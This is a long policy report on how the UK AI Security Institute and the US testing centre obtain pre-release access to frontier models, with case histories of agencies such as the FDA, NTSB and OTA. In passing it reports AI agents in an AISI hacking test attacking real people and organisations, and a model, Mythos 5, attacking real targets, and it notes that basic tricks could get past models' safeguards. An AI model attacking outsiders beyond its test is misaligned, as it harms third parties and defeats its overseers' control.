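An evaluator could make it harder to soften its findings by deciding in advance what it will publish. For each major model, it could release the same set of results in the same format by a fixed date, along with the version it received and the dates it requested and got access. A developer could still object to the rules, but staff wouldn't have to decide whether each finding was worth a dispute. The evaluator's agreements with developers would need to allow this.

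### The autumn of 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had let American organisations test the model but not AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the British government stressed that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

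On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and began the explanation with "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had said at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to include international partners.

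The request followed a summer in which Washington took more control over who could use new models. In June it temporarily blocked foreign users from getting two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could have the latest models, a choice developers had previously made. The story, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also quotes a White House official denying that the White House approves releases.

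The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. By then AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

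*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October. In practice, the gap was probably longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph's story appeared.

AISI was fortunate that its government could raise the matter with the White House. Canada or Singapore might have had to wait longer. The Telegraph said that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and company leaders together. He wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

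The episode suggests that goodwill is a weak basis for testing. The risk of offending a developer had received more attention, but Anthropic's goodwill towards AISI may not have changed at all. A developer also has to stay on good terms with its own government, and on this occasion the two governments wanted different things. AISI could not have prevented that by changing its reports.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. They suggest that the institute help build a British industry of private AI testers and lead research on new problems, such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Both would be useful, but early access also helps AISI recruit, and without it the institute would learn about dangerous abilities only when everyone else did.

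A simpler remedy for this problem would be an agreement between the two governments. The United States could have new models to itself for a fixed period, say ten days, after which AISI would get them automatically. That would give Washington time to start securing its systems, which was its stated aim, and AISI would know how long it had to wait.

### What a legal power would add

The European Union has gone furthest towards forcing developers to give evaluators access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can first ask a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. It can also do this to investigate a serious risk across the EU, in particular after a warning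 from its scientific panel. The Commission may hold talks with the developer before formally demanding access.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

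Even so, the EU's power is a poor substitute for routine testing before release. The Act doesn't require developers to wait for the Commission to test a model before releasing it. The procedure is better suited to investigating a particular concern than to quickly checking every new model. The rules also apply to models offered on the EU market, so they probably would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it.

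A British law written the same way would have had the same gap in September. A broader law, covering any frontier developer with a business in Britain, might have helped, because the White House had only made a request and Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to share the model. It would have helped less in June, when the American restrictions were binding, because a company can't obey both one country's order to share a model and another's order not to.

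British governments have considered legislation for some time. The government promised in an earlier reply to a parliamentary committee to put AISI on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026, AISI still had no power to demand a model. In a letter the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) told the chair of a parliamentary committee only that the government was keeping every possible intervention under consideration. On 12 October he said it would legislate "wherever necessary".

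The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of legal powers to get models and to restrict or halt their use. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a developer will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. It also accepts that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction, which would limit what any British law could do.

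Compulsion might also make developers less helpful. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should be independent of its department but should not be a regulator, because regulatory powers would threaten its reputation as a trusted technical body. A law can force a company to hand over a model much more easily than it can force the company's engineers to explain which of the model's failures they find strange, and AISI has said it values such conversations.

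Britain could reduce this risk by giving the power to a minister or a separate regulator, who would use it only if a developer had refused AISI. Most testing would continue as it does now, but both sides would know what would happen if talks failed. The law would also have to define what a developer must hand over. eWeek notes that a rule could cover only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. AISI's July incident involved such agents, so a definition limited to the model would leave out some of the most worrying behaviour.

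A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the US Senate on 16 September asking for mandatory, independent audits of advanced models and binding safety standards set by the government. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argues that companies decide how far their voluntary promises of transparency go. American law could matter more to AISI than anything Parliament passes, because most of the models AISI wants to test come from American companies, and Congress could guarantee allies the chance to test them or forbid it.

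## How have technical agencies stayed effective for decades, and how have others failed?

Technical agencies that stayed effective for decades usually did so by producing something that several powerful groups wanted to keep. Most of those that failed ran into trouble after control of the agency or its funding changed, and any decline in their work came later. But famous survivors are not a representative sample, and researchers know more about why agencies survive than about why they stay effective.

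### Three explanations

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory agencies become less effective as they age. In his account, public anger about an abuse leads to a law and a new agency, whose staff tackle the problem energetically. The campaigners then assume they have won and move on, while the industry keeps its lawyers and lobbyists. With less public support, the agency starts to avoid conflict and rely on precedent. Eventually it mainly protects the companies it regulates, and legislators see less reason to fund it. If Bernstein was right, a government AI evaluator will be most effective in its first years.

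In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Daniel Carpenter attributes the agency's power mainly to its reputation. Politicians, judges and companies tend to defer to an agency they believe is competent and vigilant, which gives its staff more freedom than the law alone would. Carpenter also sees reputation as a constraint, because officials have to keep satisfying the people whose good opinion they depend on.

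Legal insulation is another possible explanation. A legislature can give an agency's leaders fixed terms, limit the president's power to dismiss them, or divide a board's seats between the parties. If these protections matter most, a well-protected agency should outlast an admired one that a politician can close at will.

| Explanation | Agencies that should do well | What should go wrong first |
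|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Young ones | The public loses interest and the industry doesn't |
| Reputation | Those that powerful outsiders think competent | A visible failure, or the loss of important admirers |
| Legal insulation | Those whose law protects their leaders or money | Politicians or managers gain control of jobs or budgets |

There is little good evidence for the life-cycle theory, which holds that agencies decline as they age. *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) followed eight regulatory agencies over their whole lives. As the agencies grew older, they didn't necessarily lose political support, and they became neither more rigid nor more captured by industry. Weingast (1978) examined how Congress set several agencies' budgets and tentatively found that groups outside the industry had an influence that didn't fit the theory.

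Old agencies can also change direction. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, had let no new major airline into the market since the 1930s, much as Bernstein would have expected. But in the late 1970s its new chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, began dismantling the board's controls. Congress then passed a law to end them, and the board closed in 1985.

### How often governments close agencies

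Government agencies may close more often than many people assume. A well-known 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 closures among American agencies over half a century, but it compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so it missed any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) lists 426 American agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had closed. The paper counts an agency as closed if the government eliminated it, or if its name, location and functions all changed.

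Lewis then estimated how an agency's circumstances in a given year affected its risk of closing. The table compares agencies that are otherwise similar.

| Circumstance | Risk of closure in a given year |
|---|---|
| Congress founded the agency by law, instead of the president or a department founding it | About half |
| The president's party differs from the one in office at the founding | About 1.7 times |
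| One party controls both the White House and Congress | About twice |
| The country is at war | About 2.5 times |

Differences in agencies' yearly risk of closing add up over time. Suppose an agency without a founding law has a 5% chance of closing each year. Its chance of surviving ten years is 60%, compared with 78% for a similar agency with a founding law. If a president from the other party holds office throughout, the chances fall to 42% and 65%. The risk of closing is highest, at more than triple, when one party replaces the other in both the White House and Congress.

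A founding law helps an agency survive because only Congress can repeal it, and because the committees that oversee and fund the agency often come to defend it. But some of the effect may come from popularity, since Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that already has strong support, and that support would help the agency survive even without the law. Lewis's list also leaves out offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, and these may be easier to close.

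Good technical work can endanger an agency. Lewis gives the example of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which annoyed some members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and angered Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and split its work between two other agencies. An AI evaluator might similarly cause offence by reporting that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or that a foreign rival's is better than ministers had hoped.

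British ministers seem to pay little attention to performance when deciding which agencies to close. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the executive agencies that delivered much of the government's work between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. They were no more likely to close agencies that missed their targets than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. So publicity, which should help an agency build a reputation, can also increase its risk of being closed.

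Carpenter and Lewis point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that closing an agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. A government that is unsure whether an agency is failing may therefore prefer to wait for more evidence. This gives a new agency some time to prove itself, but a politician who objects to its purpose doesn't need evidence of failure to want it closed.

### How the FDA gained its power

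When Congress founded the FDA's predecessor in 1906, companies could sell a new drug without the agency's approval. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine that its maker had not properly tested. FDA staff worked hard to remove the rest from shops and homes, and the next year Congress gave the agency the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market.

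Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies had to turn these disasters into support for a law they already wanted, which suggests that disasters alone may not create strong regulators. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, an essay on Carpenter's book by a former FDA employee, explains that newspapers gave the deaths little coverage. Most of the victims were African-American men. The public became sympathetic only after an official report described the death of a young white girl.

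In 1962, a drug reform bill that the FDA had helped to draft was stuck in Congress. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In July, a Senate subcommittee that supported reform leaked her story to the Washington Post. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and by October Congress had authorised the FDA to require proof that drugs work. Carpenter calls Kelsey's refusal the most vivid event in building the agency's reputation (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, Harvard Gazette, 2010).

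In both cases, FDA staff did competent work that anyone could understand, allies publicised it, and the agency then gained more legal power. Its defenders included members of Congress, women's groups in the 1930s and leading academics in the 1960s. It had little legal protection from political control, because it sat inside a government department and the president could replace its head. This supports Carpenter's explanation, although the FDA also had a founding law and a product that mattered to nearly everyone.

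The FDA then used its powers to define the phases of clinical trials and make randomised trials standard, and companies built departments around its requirements. They complained that it was slow, but came to depend on knowing what evidence it would accept. An AI evaluator could gain similar influence if developers used its tests to plan their own testing, though without legal power it would have to persuade them to do so.

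The FDA's later history shows that reputation and performance can move in different directions. In 2004 the public learned that the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who rated its work on drug safety and effectiveness as good or excellent fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Yet the agency's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, largely because of industry fees, and it became the world's fastest drug reviewer. A former FDA employee, writing in Asterisk, thinks the modern FDA was far better than the admired agency of the 1970s. Having worked there may bias that opinion, but the growth in staff and the faster reviews are real.

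In 2025 the FDA lost an estimated 15% of its employees and many experienced leaders, despite a century of work and a strong legal basis. Carpenter could reply that the agency had already lost much of its reputation, but a theory that explains every success by reputation and every defeat by its decline is hard to disprove. A fairer test would measure what each group thought of the agency before politicians decided its future. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls Carpenter's book superb historical scholarship in many respects but less useful for understanding how regulators behave.

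### Accident investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and other major transport accidents. It can't fine anyone or order an airline to change a part. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also includes the FAA, the aviation regulator.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew open on a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, but the pilots landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended changes to the door and to the cabin floor, which had partly collapsed. The Federal Aviation Administration left the repairs to the manufacturer and the airlines instead of making them mandatory. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew open on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Later that year, Congress voted to take the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation,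 so that investigators would not be part of an organisation they might have to criticise.

The law gives the NTSB five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one political party. It also lets investigators demand evidence, which neither AISI nor the US centre can do. Engineers from the airline and manufacturer help establish the facts, but the board's staff lead the investigation and the board decides the cause. Nobody can use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate.

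The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without an accident that killed more than one person on board, but better aircraft, training and regulation also contributed. Pilots' unions, manufacturers, victims' families and members of Congress all use the board's findings, so it doesn't depend on one minister or party to defend it. It has been independent for half a century without obviously coming to serve the airlines' interests. The board has both a strong reputation and strong legal protection, so we can't tell from its history which matters more.

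Recent events show the limits of both. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. WTOP News' *After Reagan National midair collision probe, NTSB chair urges Congress to act* (2026) reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still asking for further action in July 2026. Carter's *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA* (2026) reported that in November the Army was planning to resume practice flights in the area and the board's head was pressing for safety changes first.

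The board has also been short of members. In August, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the retirement would leave only three of the board's five statutory seats filled unless a replacement took office before 2 October.

### Congress closes its technology advisers

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get independent advice on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives governed the office, with equal numbers from each party. By 1995 it had about 200 staff and an annual budget of about $22 million, and had produced about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to medical technology. European governments set up similar offices.

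The first change in the OTA's position came with the November 1994 election, when Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut government spending, and Congress's own staff was an obvious place to start. The OTA's main users had been committee leaders, many of them Democrats who had just lost their chairmanships. Some Republicans also remembered a 1984 OTA paper expressing doubt that President Reagan's proposed missile defences could protect the American population.

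Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried to save the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by moving its work into the Library of Congress, but he failed, and the office closed in September 1995. Its studies often took more than a year, so some arrived too late for the legislation they were meant to inform. But nobody made a strong case that its work had got worse. The OTA was cheap to run and easy to cut, and few voters would notice its closure.

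Legal protections did little to save the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It had a founding law and a governing board that neither party could control alone. Congress never repealed the law, but it stopped funding the office. The OTA's reputation was strongest among experts and foreign governments, who had no vote on its budget.

The same Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. It abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate body, but most of the staff and work moved to the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which survived. A government can therefore keep specialists after closing their agency if another technical agency takes them in.

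### NASA's safety staff lose their independence

NASA remained a prominent agency while its safety oversight weakened. After the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, a presidential commission criticised NASA's "silent safety program" and recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency. NASA created one at headquarters, but many shuttle safety staff still relied on funding from the shuttle programme, whose managers also had to meet a launch schedule.

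During the 1990s, NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce and handed much of the daily work to a contractor. NASA then had fewer of its own engineers to check the contractor's work. Insulating foam repeatedly broke off the fuel tank during launches, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem because the shuttles kept returning safely.

In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident found that safety staff had said little during the flight and lacked the independence and resources to challenge the shuttle programme. It recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

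NASA's safety staff had few outside defenders because the public judged the agency by its missions and rarely saw its internal checks. NASA's reputation may have made the problem worse by making managers overconfident. The case fits the insulation theory best, since the people the safety staff were supposed to check controlled much of their funding. Aviation certification had a similar weakness when Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf. An AI evaluator inside a department whose main task is to promote the AI industry would face a milder version of the same pressure.

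### Two digital teams

The UK Government Digital Service (GDS) started in 2011 in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. It replaced hundreds of government websites with one site, GOV.UK, which won a national design award in 2013. GDS could also block other departments' spending on technology projects it thought badly designed. Departments disliked this, but the minister in charge, Francis Maude, supported GDS in its disputes with them.

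Maude left the Cabinet Office in May 2015, and the GDS's head, Mike Bracken, left that September, as did several senior colleagues. The service's influence weakened even though the government promised it £450 million over four years that November. In 2019 a House of Commons committee concluded that the departures had slowed the government's digital progress. Departments were freer to act independently of the service, and some did so over its largest new product, an online identity system called Verify. The GDS had hoped Verify would have 25 million users by 2020, but it had only 3.6 million by February 2019.

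In 2021 the government moved much of the responsibility for digital strategy from the GDS to a new office, then merged the two in January 2025. The GDS declined and partly recovered without closing. Its early authority came mainly from a minister's personal support, which funding couldn't replace.

Its American counterpart, 18F, began in 2014 inside the General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government. Its technologists helped agencies build websites and buy software, and helped develop Login.gov, a shared system for signing in to government services. Agencies paid 18F, which encouraged it to do work they found useful. But an inspector general reported in 2016 that it had lost more than $31 million since its launch, partly because its staff spent too little time on work it could charge for.

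18F survived President Trump's first term, but early in his second, on 1 March 2025, the General Services Administration told staff overnight that it was eliminating the team, which it called non-critical. Client agencies and technologists objected, but 18F had no founding law for Congress to defend. It had been created under a Democratic president, and Republicans now held both the presidency and Congress. Lewis had found that each of these circumstances makes closure more likely.

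### Do career managers do better?

Elections and new ministers also affect who runs an agency. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) used scores that the George W. Bush administration gave to 614 federal programmes. Budget officials and agencies answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. The total score was out of 100, and results counted for half of it.

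Programmes under career managers averaged 69.6 points, compared with 63.5 for those under Senate-confirmed presidential appointees and 58.7 for those under other political appointees. After adjusting for programme type, size and origins, Lewis estimated that political appointees' programmes scored five to six points lower than career managers', a modest difference equivalent to moving from the 95th percentile to the 90th.

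Career managers had usually worked in the same agency before, which added four to six points. They had held their current jobs for an average of 38 months, compared with 17 to 20 for appointees. Ten extra months in the job added two to two and a half points. Appointees had slightly more education and much more business experience, but neither made a clear difference. Political experience did have some value, since former congressional and White House staff scored better on defining a programme's purpose.

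Heads with fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the advantage career managers had. This is some evidence for insulating agencies, but only 7% of the programmes had such heads, and Congress may have chosen fixed terms for agencies that already differed from the rest in ways Lewis couldn't measure.

The scores were partly political. Programmes that began under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower than others. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* notes earlier findings that liberal agencies and programmes fared worse in the reviews. Lewis argues that an administration would be more likely to favour its own appointees than to mark them down, so the true gap might be larger. But when he used overall grades, such as "effective" or "adequate", instead of points, he found no clear difference after the adjustments.

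*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010) examined 1,016 programmes and found that those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government reports that agencies with many appointees also do worse on a range of other measures. For a technical agency, a director who knows the work and stays for several years is probably a better choice than one with stronger political connections, though an agency in political danger may also need someone who can talk to a minister.

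### What a law can protect

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a recent attempt to protect a technical body by statute. Parliament passed the law in 2022, and the agency opened the next year. ARIA, whose model resembles DARPA's, funds research that will often fail, and the law lets it favour such research. Its failures may appear years before its successes, which makes it easy to attack, so for its first ten years the law bars ministers from using their power to dissolve it.

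By March 2026 ARIA had 86 staff and 15 programmes, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). It had committed more than £500 million to the programmes. It has already survived a change of government and a change of chief executive, both of which often cause trouble. A Conservative government created ARIA, and the Labour government that replaced it increased the agency's funding. In February 2026 Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA office director, succeeded the founding chief executive.

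The ten-year rule against closing ARIA is a good start, but it hasn't been tested, because ARIA is young and the Labour government wanted to keep it. The rule also doesn't guarantee ARIA's budget, so a future government could leave it with almost no money, much as Congress did with the OTA. Parliament could also change the law. A similar law for AISI would make it harder for a minister to close the institute, but would not by itself give it access to models.

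*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) found that American agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. But part of that insulation has since weakened. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that courts had at first applied broadly to multi-member boards (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the ruling as a major expansion of the president's control.

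Presidents had begun dismissing members of technical boards before the ruling. President Trump removed an NTSB member in May 2025. In 2026 his administration dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, according to a former member quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. A founding law would still help the US centre, because only Congress could then abolish it. But a clause in that law barring the president from dismissing the centre's director would now offer much less protection.

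Insulation can also protect an agency that deserves to close. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways and later lorries, lasted from 1887 to 1995. For decades, economists criticised it for keeping prices high and shielding companies from competition. Bernstein wrote in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that little evidence supported the claimed advantages of independent commissions. He also noted that recent presidents had treated appointments to these commissions as a low priority. An agency far from the president's control may therefore get weaker leaders.

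### Which conditions have the best support

The six histories can't establish what makes agencies effective. Historians write about the FDA because it became powerful, and less successful agencies with equally talented staff may have left few records. The FDA's reputation may have helped it survive, but it is also partly a result of survival, because the agency had decades to build it. The OTA and the GDS are useful comparisons because both had strong reputations and visible achievements, but neither kept its position.

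Lewis's list of 426 agencies includes the failures, so it is a better guide to survival. But it doesn't measure the quality of the agencies' work, and the British evidence suggests that performance has little to do with whether an agency is closed. A government that wants a good evaluator in 2040 has to protect it from its opponents and also check whether it still does its job well, for example by having outsiders repeat some of its tests.

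| Condition | Main support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A founding law | Lewis found about half the risk of closure; 18F had no such law, but the OTA did | Strong for survival, weak for quality |
| Defenders in more than one party or part of government | The FDA and NTSB had them; the OTA, GDS and 18F had too few | Moderate |
| Leaders who know the agency and stay for years | Lewis found higher programme scores; the GDS weakened after its leaders left | Moderate, because the scores were partly political |
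| Money outside the control of the people the agency checks | NASA's safety staff lacked it | Moderate; there are few cases, but the cause is clear |
| Visible work that outsiders use | It helped the FDA and NTSB but didn't save the OTA | Moderate as a help, weak as a protection |
| Limits on dismissing leaders | Insulated agencies lasted longer, and heads with fixed terms scored higher | Moderate for survival, weak for quality; now much harder to provide in the United States |
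| Youth | Studies of agencies over time contradict Bernstein | Very weak |

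## What do the British and American institutes show after three years?

After three years, both institutes still test unreleased models, but only the British one regularly publishes its findings. The US centre stopped publishing reports on individual models in June 2026, has had no permanent director since July, and now answers partly to the White House. Developers have confirmed that both institutes' tests led them to repair safeguards. Neither institute is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release.

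### Founding and new names

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week of November 2023, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a head start. Rishi Sunak's government created it from a taskforce that had been hiring AI researchers for months, while the US Commerce Department had to build a team from nothing. By the following spring, AISI had tested a frontier model before its release. It had also tested publicly available models and found that even basic tricks could get past their safeguards.

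Neither institute has a founding law. Ministers created AISI by their own decision, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out. The American institute carried out duties set by President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later. With no founding law and Republicans controlling the White House and Congress, the institute was in the same weak position as 18F, the federal digital team that closed that March.

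The centre may have survived because the new administration found a use for it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name and gave it a narrower job. It would look for demonstrable dangers, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign models. Lutnick also wanted it to oppose foreign rules that might burden American companies, which fits poorly with its role of testing those companies' products.

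Britain had already made a milder change in February 2025, when "safety" became "security" in AISI's name as well. The government removed bias and discrimination from the institute's remit, and Rost questions whose concerns it now serves. But AISI's work still covered more than criminals and hostile states. In a 2025 letter, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, warned that risks might also come from the models themselves. AISI kept researchers working on those risks, and in October 2026 they were able to investigate why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets.

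The centre's latest name is weak evidence of what it does, because agencies with no role in testing models also had to adopt the term "super intelligence". In *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, Dinner (2026) describes NASA officials rushing to change the agency's communications and digital systems.

### Directors come and go

AISI's leadership has changed more than its reputation for stability suggests. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, ran it in its early years. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, followed as interim director and still held that title in June 2026, according to AISI. By September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI when the institute began. Nate Burnikell was a director alongside him by late November.

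De Zoete's return shows that AISI has support across parties, since a Labour government now relies on a Conservative prime minister's former adviser to run it. Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, has also publicly credited Sunak with founding the institute. The FDA and the NTSB also had defenders in more than one party.

AISI also lost its full-time technical leader that autumn. Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, left both jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. AISI can still ask for her advice, but she can't supervise a hundred technical staff day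 to day alongside her other work.

Leadership at the US centre was far less stable. The department removed Collin Burns within days in April 2026. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

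Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has filled in as acting director. He took charge of NIST on 30 June and became responsible for the centre as well within about a month. An acting director can keep tests going, but Raman also has a large agency to run, and a developer negotiating access would reasonably wonder whether his successor at the centre will honour what he agrees.

### Who the testers answer to

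The US centre is formally part of NIST, but its chain of command is less clear in practice. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same account, Lutnick had invited the two men in April to help manage the centre.

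A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. That is a sensible reason, because a president can't use test results that arrive too late. The move would also give Cairncross, whose office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold models back from AISI, a role in directing AISI's closest partner.

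The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press said that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The informality is itself a problem, because a formal reporting line would at least show who had the authority to ask a tester to soften a finding. No one has produced evidence of a request to soften a finding. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

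AISI has been close to the head of government too, so closeness to political leaders doesn't by itself stop a testing body from publishing. Leung advised the prime minister while she was running AISI's technical work, and its directors write to him directly. AJ Bell reports that Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. AISI's website still places the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although Narayan's posts are now in the Cabinet Office and another department.

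Legislators in both countries have struggled to get answers. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI took almost two months to respond and then offered a date when members would be away for the party conferences. Byrne told de Zoete that Parliament doesn't expect public institutions to behave this way. The committee's report in November still praised AISI's work as "invaluable".

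The incident shows how informal AISI's accountability is, though a slow reply isn't a scandal during a busy summer, when AISI's own agents had just attacked outsiders. Rost notes that if a developer refuses to let AISI test a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. In September the news about Mythos 5.1 came from the Financial Times.

### What each still publishes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results for named models, including its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. It also publishes research on broader questions, such as a May report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public survey of its own results, came out in December 2025 and drew on tests since November 2023.

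Because AISI publishes its findings, outsiders can see when they go out of date. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. Seven months later, agents in an AISI hacking test were attacking real people and organisations.

The US centre also used to make such comparisons possible through its reports on o1 and on Chinese models. Its total is more than 40 evaluations, and AISI's is more than 30 models. These totals are not directly comparable, since one model can have several evaluations, but they are no evidence that the American testers were less busy.

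The centre stopped publishing reports on individual models in June 2026. Members of Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a stronger inspector, but OpenAI may value the technical help or prefer one federal tester to fifty sets of state rules.

The administration hasn't publicly explained the halt. Money probably wasn't the cause, because the centre had published reports before on a similar budget. The vacant directorship can't have been the cause either, since Fall was still in charge in June. The timing fits better with the White House's growing role and with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and created a classified system for testing models. But two events in the same month are weak evidence of a connection, and secrecy about unreleased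 models wouldn't explain a halt to reports on models that anyone can download.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the centre. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals, where the same knowledge could help make a medicine or a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%.

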